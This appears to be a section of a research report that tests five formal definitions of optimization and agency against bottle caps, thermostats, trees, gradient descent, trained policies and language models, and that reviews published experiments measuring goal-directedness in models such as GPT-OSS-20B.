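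## Verdicts on physical objects, thermostats and living things

A good definition should exclude some things as well as include easy cases such as a mouse looking for cheese. The cases here range from a bottle cap to a human liver. Nobody has published default probabilities for most of them, so calculations that need one use 1 in 1,024, which makes the best outcome worth 10 bits. Verdicts and figures without a named author are this report's own.

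### The bottle cap

Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, worried that a programmer might train a neural network without realizing that it had become an optimizer, perhaps for a different goal. He wanted a definition that people could check by reading an algorithm before they ran it. Many definitions instead count a system as optimizing for something if there is much more of that thing than there would be if the system were missing or did something random.

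A bottle cap passes that test, because without it the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski and objects that the cap is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in.

If one open bottle in 1,024 would still have its water after a month, the cap scores 10 bits of optimization power. Counting arrangements of molecules gives a far larger figure. A half-litre bottle holds about 1.7 × 10²⁵ water molecules. If each were equally likely to be anywhere in a room 100,000 times the size of the bottle, keeping them all inside would score about 3 × 10²⁶ bits.

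Filan concedes that the cap is not an optimizer on Yudkowsky's full account, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than any goal. He is uncomfortable with this argument because an optimizer that makes complicated mistakes may also be easiest to predict from its source code, and he thinks it should still count as an optimizer.

*The ground of optimization* excludes the bottle cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the basin of attraction and the target set are the same. A molecule outside the bottle also has no tendency to go back in. The closed bottle is an optimizing system, however, if the target is "nearly all the water at the bottom". The basin then includes every arrangement of water inside the bottle, and the water settles at the bottom again after someone shakes the bottle.

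In the device-or-agent test, the cap outputs "stay" at every step. Suppose half the weight in the device class goes to the rule "it never moves" and half to the usual average. The agent class has one goal, for which staying is best, and allows for mistakes. After 100 steps, the odds are 51 to 1 in favour of a device. Giving half the agent class's weight to an agent that never makes mistakes makes the odds even, so the verdict depends on whether "rigid" counts as simpler than "wants to stay".

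The cap's MEG is zero if it has only one option. If the analyst treats "tight or loose" as its decision, being tight is the only best policy, and the cap's MEG is the maximum of 1 bit. The cap fails the adaptation criterion because it would stay tight even if loose caps began to hold water better, though its manufacturer would presumably redesign it.

A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. If left undisturbed, it and an ordinary cap both keep the water in and get the same number of bits. If someone unscrews them, only the superintelligent cap climbs back on. Its basin is therefore larger than its target set, and it passes the adaptation criterion if it would change its methods when they stopped working.

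### The rock in the pipe

Suppose rocks come in 1,024 equally likely sizes and only one size stops the flow completely. A rock of that size scores 10 bits of optimization power.

The rock also scores 10 bits on MEG if the analyst treats its size as the decision, because that size is the only best policy out of 1,024. MacDermott and colleagues allow this, since they let the analyst hypothesise that any variable is a decision. But MEG measures a policy, and one rock may not be enough to identify that policy. The score of 10 bits assumes that a rock of the same size would arrive every time. If a river instead washes rocks of all sizes toward the pipe equally often, the policy is uniformly random and its MEG is zero.

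If someone pulls the rock out and leaves it beside the pipe, it will stay there, so the rock and pipe are not an optimizing system. The verdict would change if the pipe had a funnel-shaped mouth and the current were strong enough to carry a dislodged rock back into the hole. The system would then recover from small displacements, although the rock would be just as passive as before.

Kenton and colleagues deny that the rock is an agent, since it would not adapt to a wider pipe. They worry that the device-or-agent test might classify it as one, but this worry doesn't apply if the devices include "it stays where it is".

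### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. The basin contains every position in the valley, and the target set contains the low points. The ball recovers from changes to its position or speed, but not from every kind of change; for example, it would stop rolling if someone turned it into a cube.

If the default makes the ball equally likely to be on any of 1,024 patches of ground, reaching the lowest patch scores 10 bits. If the default includes gravity, the ball would reach that patch anyway, so it scores zero.

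More surprisingly, MEG can give the ball the same score as the perfect mouse. Suppose the ball starts on the left or right slope with equal probability, and the analyst treats its direction as a decision and reaching the bottom as the goal. This is the same causal model as the mouse and the cheese, and the ball always takes the single best direction, so it scores 1 bit.

One could object that a ball can't choose to roll uphill, so it has only one option and would score zero. That seems the better answer, but it requires the analyst to decide which options are real before applying the measure, which comes close to deciding in advance what can have goals.

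A ball with a robot that can lift it over barriers is a more robust system than the ball alone. Flint places the two systems on a continuous range. The other definitions distinguish them only when a barrier is in the way, because otherwise the robot adds nothing to the score. If a barrier would stop seven balls in eight, getting the ball past it scores 3 bits.

Barriers affect MEG in a similar way. If a barrier completely blocks the ball in half the trials, the ball's direction makes no difference in those trials, and its average score falls to 0.5 bits. A robot that pushes the ball the right way and clears every barrier still averages 1 bit.

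Orseau and colleagues say that Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a goal does, and this seems equally true of the ball. A goal can predict the robot's moves better, however. Suppose the robot faces ten layouts of barriers, twice each, and always makes the one correct move out of four. A device class that has to learn each layout separately gives this record a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, while a single goal gives it 1/21, so the odds are about 480 million to 1 in favour of an agent.

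To apply the adaptation criterion, suppose someone installs a conveyor belt that carries every ball arriving by the usual route back to the top. A robot that can learn would find another route, but the ball would keep rolling onto the belt. Reshaping the valley does change which way the ball rolls. Under the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, this does not count as adaptation, because the ball would follow the new slope even if its direction had no effect on where it ended up.

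### Billiard balls, satellites and the universe

Flint says that moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. He adds that the table isn't robust in any respect. But if the target set is "all balls at rest", the table qualifies as an optimizing system. The balls reach that set from almost any starting arrangement, with or without the nudge, and states in which nothing moves are a tiny part of all possible states.

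Flint accepts a valley with several low points, where a nudge may send the ball to a different one, so he would have trouble replying that a target must specify where the balls stop. The ball in the valley also depends on friction, since it would otherwise roll back and forth forever. He would therefore also have trouble dismissing the verdict as uninteresting because friction brings almost everything to rest.

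The other definitions are less generous to the target "at rest". It scores zero bits if the default is an ordinary table, where the balls always stop. MEG is zero as well, even if the analyst treats a ball's direction as a decision, because the ball stops whichever way it rolls. By contrast, suppose someone had wanted one exact final arrangement of 15 balls, with 1,024 equally likely spots for each ball. Getting it would score 150 bits, even if nobody had done anything to bring it about. (This ignores the fact that two balls can't share a spot.)

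Flint treats the satellite in two incompatible ways. He first says it is not an optimizing system, because a nudged satellite has no tendency to return to its old orbit. He later uses an orbiting satellite to illustrate a limit cycle, which he describes as a loop of states that all belong to the target set. The first verdict is right, because a loop is a limit cycle only if the system approaches it from nearby states, and a nudged satellite moves to a neighbouring orbit instead.

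The answer changes with the target. If the target is "in some orbit", the satellite resembles the bottle cap, because it starts in the target set and stays there. A satellite low enough for the atmosphere to slow it down will eventually fall, even after a small nudge, so it is an optimizing system for the target "no longer in orbit". Adding thrusters and a controller that correct its course makes it an optimizing system for one particular orbit.

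A box of 100 gas particles shows why Flint considers the universe, with maximum disorder as its target, an extremely weak optimizing system at most. If each particle is equally likely to be in either half, about 96% of arrangements have between 40 and 60 particles on the left. Reaching that range scores only 0.05 bits, even if all the particles started on the left, while reaching the arrangement with all 100 on the left would score 100 bits. With more particles, the share of arrangements close to an even split approaches 100%.

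The remaining three definitions give no verdict on the universe because it has no inputs or outputs to record, nobody has named a decision variable for it, and no experimenter can stand outside it and make a lasting change to it.

### The thermostat

The dispute about thermostats is older than any of the five definitions. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that a machine behaves purposefully if it uses feedback to reduce its distance from a goal, as a target-seeking torpedo does. In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can have beliefs.

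McGregor and colleagues cite the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske for the view that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent without truly being one. They also cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which counts simple feedback systems as agents. McGregor and colleagues leave the question of true agency open. They want a theory that explains in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, even if it isn't truly one.

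Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C in a house that the heater can keep at most 40 degrees warmer than the outside. The system includes the house, the heater and a power supply. When the outside temperature is between −20 and 20 °C, the house returns to about 20 °C after someone opens a window for a while, so the system is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. It fails on colder days because the heater is too weak, and on hotter days because it can't cool the house. Cutting a wire also stops it working. Unlike the ball in the valley, the system is easy to retarget, since changing a few bits of memory in a digital thermostat changes the temperature the house returns to.

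If the house would be close to 20 degrees for only one hour in 16 without the thermostat, the thermostat scores 4 bits for keeping it there. In spring, the house might be close to 20 degrees half the time anyway, and the same thermostat would score 1 bit.

Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain an intentional stance. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because a rule that starts the heating when the temperature is too low describes it about as simply as the goal of keeping the temperature close to the setting.

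But their formulas don't give exactly even odds. Like the mouse with two smells, a thermostat has two inputs ("too cold" and "too warm"), two outputs (heater on and heater off) and one correct output for each input. So after 50 correct responses to each reading, the odds are 26 to 1 in favour of an agent. That is weak evidence compared with the robot's 480 million to 1 after only 20 moves. The informal verdict still seems reasonable, since a thermostat does very little that a goal could help explain.

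MEG doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the perfect mouse either. If both readings are equally common and the correct switch position is always uniquely best, the thermostat scores 1 bit per reading. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats a warm house and lets a cold one get colder, gets the same score because MEG is unsigned.

Kenton and colleagues apply the adaptation criterion to a thermostat by imagining that its heater is changed to cool the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so it isn't an agent. If the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its creation process together are an agent.

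Kenton and colleagues' verdict applies only to thermostats with a fixed rule. A thermostat that records what happens after each switch, and reverses its rule if the room keeps moving the wrong way, would pass their test even if its designers were left out. In a house with a normal heater, it would behave exactly like the simple one, so one couldn't tell which kind a thermostat is from a winter of ordinary operation.

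### Trees, bacteria and bubbles

Flint analyses a tree in a sealed region, 100 metres on each side, that also contains soil and air. Most arrangements of the atoms in that region are a hazy gas. The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, including a seed in the ground, and the target set contains those in which the tree has reached its maximum size. Even a tree cut at the base of its trunk can sprout again, so Flint has no doubt that the tree is an optimizing system.

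Flint considers two candidates for the part of the tree that does the optimizing. Natural selection may explain where the tree came from, but it isn't a physical part of the sealed region and doesn't drive this tree's growth. DNA looks more promising, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life. But each cell has its own copy, and a copy does nothing without the cell's machinery and the energy and water that the rest of the tree supplies. He concludes that the tree doesn't divide into an engine and an object of optimization.

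The number of bits depends almost entirely on the default. If the default treats all arrangements of the atoms as equally likely, the grown tree gets an extremely high score. If the default is instead based on how often seeds grow to full size in such soil, and one in 1,024 does, the tree scores 10 bits. On that kind of default, a healthy sapling that was almost certain to grow scores close to zero.

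Suppose light comes from the left or right and the tree always bends toward it. The record again has the same form as the mouse's. After 100 trials, the device-or-agent test gives odds of 26 to 1 in favour of an agent, and MEG gives the tree 1 bit per trial for the goal of getting more light. If the record also included roots growing toward water and shoots replacing lost branches, a single goal, growing, would account for more kinds of behaviour, so the odds would probably increase.

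Adaptation is harder to assess. Suppose a lamp dims whenever the tree bends toward it and brightens whenever the tree bends away. A tree that only bends toward light would fail the criterion, but a real one might respond to the loss of light in some other way, and only an experiment would show whether it does. If the arrangement lasted for many generations, natural selection would presumably favour trees that bend away. Kenton and colleagues' definition could therefore count the tree together with natural selection as an agent, even though Flint has good reasons to leave natural selection out of his system.

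People may be too quick to call living things optimizers because they look alive. A commenter on Filan's post compares a bacterium, which moves toward sugar, grows and divides, with a bubble in boiling water, which moves toward lower pressure, grows and sometimes splits. The commenter argues that people see an agent only where they don't understand the mechanism, and that optimizers exist only in the observer's mind. Filan disagrees because a program that implements UCB (an algorithm that learns which of several options gives the most reward) still seems to him to be optimizing, even though he can fully understand and reproduce it.

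Flint's definition includes both the bubble and the bacterium. The bubble qualifies because it reaches the surface from almost anywhere in the pot, even if someone stirs the water. The adaptation criterion excludes the bubble because it would rise whatever happened at the surface. But the criterion also excludes a bacterium with a fixed rule for following sugar, unless the system's boundary includes the evolution that produced the rule.

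### The liver and the Go player

Filan found his bottle cap example less than compelling, so he offered a second one, his own liver. A liver is hard to describe, so the objection that a simple physical description is available does not apply. Filan would earn nothing without his liver, and it is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

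If a person without a working liver had a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning as much, the liver would score 10 bits for income. Flint accepts that the person, together with the wider economy, is an optimizing system for money. He thinks asking whether the liver is the optimizer makes no more sense than asking whether a fuel pump is a car's true "engine of locomotion". The car can't move without the pump, but the pump alone isn't responsible for the movement.

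A commenter on Filan's post suggested that the liver affects income only through health, so it is better to think of it as optimizing health. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate variables partly supports this, because it implies that the liver scores at least as high for health as for income if it affects income only through health. But if the liver can only work or fail, it scores the full 1 bit for both, so MEG gives no reason to prefer health. The commenter also noticed that the same argument could be repeated for effects closer and closer to the liver, until it optimized only its own specific physical effects, and wanted a penalty for complicated descriptions to prevent this.

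Another proposal in the comments is based on the fact that optimizers produced both the cap and the liver. A system would count as "downstream" of an optimizer if the optimizer's objective reaches much higher values because the system exists. Filan objected that this would make the Earth's crust downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter replied that the optimizer must also have helped cause the system, which rules out the crust.

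The liver responds to the blood and has no access to the bank balance, so a device class that includes its chemistry should predict its behaviour better than a goal about money. The verdict is clearest under the adaptation criterion. Suppose medical trials started paying people with liver disease more than they could earn by working. Some people might change their behaviour to get the money, but no liver would start failing because of it, so the liver is not an agent for income. Whether it is an agent for healthy blood depends on whether it would respond the same way if its output no longer affected the blood.

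In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes the opposite case, in which an optimizer seems to make things worse. He imagines playing Go without knowing that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he disappears or starts playing very badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, even though he is trying to win.

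Suppose Filan wins 60% of the time and Shin would win 99%. If the default is Filan's absence, a win scores only 0.01 bits. If the default is instead random play with no master in the room, and random play wins one game in 1,024, a win scores 10 bits. Filan thinks Flint's definition correctly classifies him as optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

MEG has trouble with this case because it uses the real environment. If the choice is between playing well and playing badly, playing badly wins more games because it brings in Shin. Filan always plays well, which is the worse option, so he scores 1 bit, or −1 with the optional sign, the same as the mouse that always steps away from the cheese. Orseau and colleagues' general framework can avoid this because it allows the agent's model of the environment to be imperfect. Under Filan's mistaken model, playing well is the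 best choice, so his moves are evidence that he is an agent trying to win.

A reply to Filan's post argues that if he wanted his side to win at any cost, not letting Shin play would be a shortcoming in his optimization. But he may want to win by himself. The adaptation criterion could distinguish these goals. Once he knows that Shin is there in every game, he will hand over the board if he only wants his side to win, and keep playing if he wants to win by himself.

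### The verdicts side by side

An asterisk marks a published verdict. The other entries are own working and use the inputs given above.

| Case | Optimization power | Optimizing system | Device or agent | MEG | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | 10 bits, but not an optimizer on Yudkowsky's full account* | No* | Device, or even odds | 0, or 1 bit if tightness is its decision | No |
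| Rock in a pipe | 10 bits | No | Device, though possibly an agent according to Kenton and colleagues* | 10 bits, or 0 if sizes arrive at random | No* |
| Ball in a valley | 10 bits, or 0 if the default includes gravity | Yes, weakly* | Device | 1 bit, or 0 if it has only one option | No |
| Ball with a robot | 3 bits with the barrier, 0 without | Yes, more robustly* | Agent | 1 bit | Yes, if the robot can learn |
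| Billiard balls, exact arrangement | 150 bits | No* | Device | No answer until someone names a decision | No |
| Billiard balls, at rest | 0 | Yes | Device | 0 | No |
| Satellite without thrusters, one orbit | 10 bits if 1,024 orbits were equally likely | No*, despite the later limit-cycle example | Device | 0, with only one option | No |
| Universe, maximum disorder | Close to 0 | No, or extremely weakly* | No answer | No answer | No answer |
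| Thermostat with a fixed rule | 4 bits in winter, 1 in spring | Yes | Knife edge*, or agent at 26 to 1 | 1 bit | No*, but yes with its designers* |
| Tree | From close to 0 to astronomically high | Yes* | Agent, 26 to 1 for bending toward light | 1 bit for light | No answer without an experiment |
| Liver, for income | 10 bits | No answer for the liver*, yes for the person and economy* | Device | 1 bit | No |
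| Go player with a master behind him | 0.01 bits for a win, or 10 against random play | Yes, according to Filan* | Agent, with his own model of the game | 1 bit, or −1 with the sign | Yes, if he would hand over the board to win |

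## Verdicts on programs, trained policies and language models

Software is good for comparing the definitions because an experimenter can rerun a program, change one line of it, or replace its surroundings. Similar experiments are hard to do with a tree. As with the physical objects, verdicts and figures without a named author are this report's own work.

### Gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters to reduce an error called the loss. Flint's square root program also uses gradient descent, and it is an optimizing system if the analyst keeps the basin within the right limits.

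Altair agrees that gradient descent optimizes but denies that it is an agent, because it never has to choose between gambles. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone asked whether gradient descent would be an agent under the definition in *Discovering Agents*. Altair replied that calling it one made sense under that definition, but that he was using the word differently. He thought a definition under which gradient descent is an agent was far from everyday use.

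Another commenter asked how one could define "agent" mathematically so that gradient descent has no utility function. Everything has a utility function if trivial ones count, so the definition would have to exclude those. The commenter suggested excluding any utility function that at some point assigns equal utility to all the futures still possible, and thought that a goal concerning only a network's weights would fail this test after a finite time. Altair wasn't certain of his own position, and said someone might find a way to describe gradient descent as calculating an expected utility.

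The adaptation criterion classifies two versions of the same algorithm differently. Suppose two programs adjust a number w to reduce the loss (w − 3)². The first has the slope formula, 2(w − 3), written into its code. The second measures the loss slightly to either side of w and moves w toward the side where the loss is lower. Both bring w close to 3.

If someone permanently changes the loss to (w + 1)², the first program still moves w to 3, while the second moves it to −1. If the loss no longer depended on w, the second program's two measurements would always be equal and w would stay put. The second program's response to the loss therefore depends on whether w affects the loss, so it passes the full procedure of Kenton and colleagues. The first program fails for the same reason as the thermostat, though the program and its programmer together would pass. Ordinary training software resembles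 the second program because it computes the slope from whatever loss the programmer supplies.

However, gradient descent adapts only locally. The loss (w² − 1)² + 0.1w has a deeper valley near −1 and a shallower one near 1. Changing the plus sign before 0.1w to a minus makes the valley near 1 the deeper one. Starting at 0.5 with small steps, gradient descent ends at 0.987 with the plus sign and 1.012 with the minus sign. An ideal agent would have switched from the valley near −1 to the one near 1. Gradient descent ends in the valley near 1 both times, so an experimenter who recorded only the valley would see no adaptation.

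MEG has the same limitation. If the target is a lower loss after the next step, and w can move left or right, gradient descent scores the full 1 bit per step. If the target is instead the deeper of two equally wide valleys, and the start is equally likely to be in either, gradient descent succeeds half the time and scores zero.

### A frozen policy and its training process

In reinforcement learning, developers train a policy by rewarding it and often freeze its parameters before using it. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy, because most such policies would behave differently only after retraining in a different environment.

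Psychologists similarly distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* describes habits as relatively insensitive to the value of the result, and goal-directed behaviour as selecting actions by their outcomes. By the adaptation criterion, a frozen policy is a habit, even if it took a lot of goal-directed training to produce.

Suppose a warehouse robot reads one of four equally common labels and enters one of four corridors, only one of which is correct for that label. After training, it always chooses correctly. Then someone permanently rearranges the corridors so that every label requires a different choice. One copy of the robot has frozen parameters, and another continues to train until it always chooses correctly again.

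| Test | Frozen policy | Policy with continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power before the change | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Optimization power after the change | 0 | 2 bits |
| MEG before the change | 2 bits, the maximum* | 2 bits, the maximum* |
| MEG after the change | 0.42 bits, or −0.42 with the sign | 2 bits |
| Device or agent, 100 trials before the change | Agent, 1 trillion to 1 | Agent, 1 trillion to 1 |
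| Device or agent, with 100 more trials after it | Device, 7 × 10⁸⁰ to 1 | Agent, 7 × 10²⁵ to 1 |
| Adaptation | No* | Yes* |

An asterisk marks a verdict that follows directly from the published work. For MEG, that work is MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on the highest possible score. The default for optimization power and MEG is a random choice of corridor. In the second device-or-agent test, the devices can react to the rearrangement as well as to the label, and the extra trials begin after retraining has finished.

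Flint's definition counts both robots as part of an optimizing system before the change, if they can read the label again after someone moves them. If someone overwrites their parameters, only the second robot can recover, because continued training can restore its policy. Training therefore widens the basin of attraction to include states in which the policy is damaged.

The verdict on the frozen policy might not help anyone worried about deployed systems, since a frozen policy can still do harm. Kenton and colleagues reply that the notion of agency relevant to detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes how the system was created. This is reasonable if the policy learned the goal the developers rewarded, but it may have learned something else.

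Suppose that during training, the correct corridor was always the only lit one, and the policy learned to follow the light. Changing which deliveries earn a reward would change the result of training, so the procedure identifies successful delivery as the training process's goal. In a new building where the lighting is unrelated to the labels, the frozen policy still follows the light. Its MEG there is 2 bits for reaching the light and zero for delivering parcels. An analyst who examined only the system that includes the training process would therefore name the wrong goal for the robot in the new building.

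### Policies that adapt within an episode

A policy with a memory can change its behaviour even when its parameters are frozen, because it can discover how its actions work before the episode ends. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by saying that a frozen policy is not an agent "in general". In their detailed account of the mouse, they assume that it can learn only from earlier episodes.

A hypothetical machine has two buttons, each of which either always pays or never pays. An episode lasts ten presses. One frozen policy starts with the left button, then presses the same button again if it paid and switches if it didn't. This policy earns ten payments if only the left button pays, and nine if only the right button pays.

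If a trial is a whole episode, the policy is the rule "repeat or switch", which stays the same whatever the buttons do, so the verdict is no. If a trial is a single press after the first few, the policy is "left" in one case and "right" in the other, so it seems to adapt.

However, the full procedure also tests the policy when the presses have no effect on the payments. The policy stays on the left button if the machine pays for every press, and keeps alternating if the machine never pays. The procedure rejects the policy because it still responds to the payments when its choices make no difference to them.

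Another frozen policy tries each button once, then keeps pressing the one that gave a reward, or the left one if there was no difference. This policy passes after its first two presses, because it responds when only one button gives rewards but settles on the left whenever rewards don't depend on its choice. It earns nine rewards per episode whichever button gives them, which is slightly fewer on average than the policy that fails. Adaptation in this sense depends on why behaviour changes, and it doesn't always come with better results.

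A language model can also change its behaviour while its parameters stay fixed, because earlier text in a conversation influences what it writes next. The general verdict on frozen policies therefore isn't enough to determine whether it is an agent. To test that, an evaluator has to choose the length of a trial and change the consequences of the model's actions in a way the model can detect.

### A lookup table with the same answers

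A lookup table stores an action for every situation and does no other calculation. A table with only four rows can copy the trained warehouse robot. It sends every parcel down the correct corridor and scores 2 bits on both optimization power and MEG, as the robot does. The device-or-agent test also gives both the same odds, because their records are identical.

MEG can't distinguish the table from the robot, because its definition uses only the probabilities of the actions in each situation. Any two systems with the same policy in the same environment get the same score. Penalising long descriptions doesn't help the device-or-agent test distinguish them either. The penalty applies to possible explanations of the behaviour, and a short goal-based explanation fits the table's behaviour as well as the robot's.

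The adaptation criterion separates the original policy from the table if the policy keeps learning and the table doesn't. It can't separate the table from a frozen policy, since both fail. It also can't separate a policy that adapts within an episode from a sufficiently large table. For the machine with two buttons, a table with 349,525 rows can list every history of presses and payments before each of the ten presses. The table would switch buttons exactly when the original did, so it would pass or fail the same tests.

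Most such tables are too large to build in practice. In an open 10 by 10 grid, a table needs 9,900 rows to cover every pair of different positions for an agent and its goal. If each of the other 98 squares can be either open or a wall, it needs about 3 × 10³³ rows. A system that performs well across many of these grids must use a method that takes less storage than listing every answer, though its behaviour doesn't show which method.

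One option is to consider where the table came from. Somebody probably filled it by copying a policy that already worked, and would copy a new one if the corridors changed. The table and that person together pass the adaptation criterion, as the thermostat and its designers do. The other option is to look inside the system, as in one of the language model experiments below.

### What to score in a language model

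Scoring a language model's text means scoring its actions, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy can get the maximum score for its own actions.

Suppose a model chooses each word from a vocabulary of 50,000. If it always makes the same choice in the same situation, it scores 15.6 bits per word whatever it writes, so a model that repeats "the" forever scores as much as one that writes a correct proof. If each choice is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, the score is 12.6 bits. The score measures how predictable the text is and doesn't identify any purpose the text might have.

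The target should therefore be some effect of the text, and the score depends on which effect is chosen. Suppose an assistant's answers are long and correct 80% of the time, short and correct 10%, long and wrong 5%, and short and wrong 5%.

| Target | MEG per answer |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.53 bits |
| Length | 0.39 bits |
| Both, with any utility function over the four combinations | 0.98 bits |

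All three scores describe the same behaviour. The length score could come from a preference for long answers, or it could arise because correct answers to these questions tend to be long. Distinguishing these explanations requires questions with short correct answers.

The target should include any instructions, as with the courier and her labels. If half the users ask for short answers, half ask for long ones, and the model always complies, its score is zero for any utility function over length alone. Including the request in the target raises the score to 1 bit.

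The adaptation criterion instead requires an analyst to choose which part of the training to include. Developers usually train a language model in phases, first to predict text and then to produce answers that earn a high rating. Changing what counts as success in either phase would produce a different model. An analyst who includes both phases may therefore find two objectives, while one who includes only the second finds one.

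### Using abilities in a larger task

Researchers have measured goal-directedness in language models, though not with any of the five definitions exactly. An early attempt was a July 2024 report by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn on the forum LessWrong. Later that year, Xu and Rivera proposed another measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), but they tested it on policies in small Markov decision processes and discussed language models only as a possible extension. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* places both among the studies that treat goal-directedness as a tendency to achieve a goal, without separating it from ability. The paper's own measure is

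GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return given the system's abilities − random return)

where the return is the expected total reward. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower that averages 15 cm. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

The formula resembles a commenter's earlier suggestion to measure optimization as the fraction of possible improvement achieved, but it counts only improvement within the system's ability as possible. GD is closest to MEG, which also takes a goal from the analyst and compares the system with random choice. Two models that both average 16 cm have the same MEG, but if one could average 17 cm and the other has reached its limit, the first scores 0.5 on GD and the second scores 1.

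The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025:

- Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash;
- GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o;
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models worked in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose errors had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In another, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required them to build those towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one they chose and a 20% chance of a distracting excerpt from Wikipedia. The last task added measuring to the requirements of the third.

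To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers gave it the parts of each task separately. For example, they recorded how large its errors were when it only had to measure one block. They then used these results to simulate 10,000 attempts by a model that fully used its abilities.

No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the tower task that required measuring or on the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the data couldn't rule out full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, higher than any block could be.

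A single measurement is often not enough. If two blocks are 9 and 8 cm high, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, while averaging ten measurements of each does so 0.4% of the time (own working).

High ability did not guarantee a high score for goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower. No model did this second task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got very high scores because they used the ability they had.

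Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the measuring task, but not nearly enough to close the gap. Telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened its performance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which the paper takes as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task.

A model may also score low because its developers trained it to keep its answers short, a goal that competes with careful measuring. The paper acknowledges this and says it measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A score can also be too high, because the researchers will underestimate a model's abilities if it makes too little effort on the separate parts as well. In the example above, a model that could average 17 cm but appeared able to reach only 16 cm would score 1 instead of 0.5 (own working).

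Another experiment resembles Flint's building site, where someone removes walls overnight. The models had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down when it reached a certain height, and the models could then rebuild it or give up. Their willingness to rebuild mostly matched their scores, except among the Gemini models. The experiment tests recovery from only one kind of disturbance. None of the tasks made a lasting change to what the actions did, so the adaptation criterion remains untested. The models tested are also well behind current ones, so these results shouldn't be used to judge current models.

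### Keys, doors and decoded maps

Arghal and colleagues studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in more depth. The model was given a complete grid as text and moved toward a goal one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from fully open to mazes with only one route between any two squares. They tested ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

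The model's moves were optimal 100% of the time in open grids and 66.6% of the time in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model responded to the layout of the task rather than following, say, a habit of moving right.

These results allow a rough MEG calculation. If the target is to shorten the route with each move, exactly one of the four moves in a maze succeeds, so an accuracy of 66.6% gives about 0.55 bits per move out of a possible 2. In open grids, one or two moves may be optimal, so a model that is always right scores between 1 and 2 bits (own working). The published accuracies are not compared with chance, which would be higher in the open grids.

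Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes in those grids were moves toward the key.

Removing the door comes closest to testing the adaptation criterion, because it changes what collecting the key achieves. The drop from 100% to 17% is what one would expect if the model collected the key to get through the door. The remaining attraction to the key looks more like a habit, and Arghal and colleagues suspect an association learned from games, where keys usually help. But the model could see in each grid whether there was a door, so a fixed policy that reacts to doors, or a lookup table, would produce the same change.

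In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Choosing between the routes at random would give a result this high with a probability of about 1% or less, but the model might have preferred that route even without the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without. The researchers describe 100 pairs of runs, but these percentages are only consistent with 49 or 98 pairs. With either number, the difference in success rates is small enough to be chance (own working).

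The researchers also trained probes to predict, from the model's internal activity, what each square of the grid contained. The best probe was right for about 70% of squares. Its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids. This part of the study is closest to the intentional stance, because it is an attempt to find the beliefs that would make the model's moves rational.

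On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain many of the model's failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does. But some of the matches must be coincidence. In an open grid, any given move is optimal for a little under half of the possible goal positions (own working). The match rates of 82% and 88% in grids with few walls are well above that, but the rates of 37% to 50% in grids with many walls are much less convincing. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded one, at about 87% against 82.5%.

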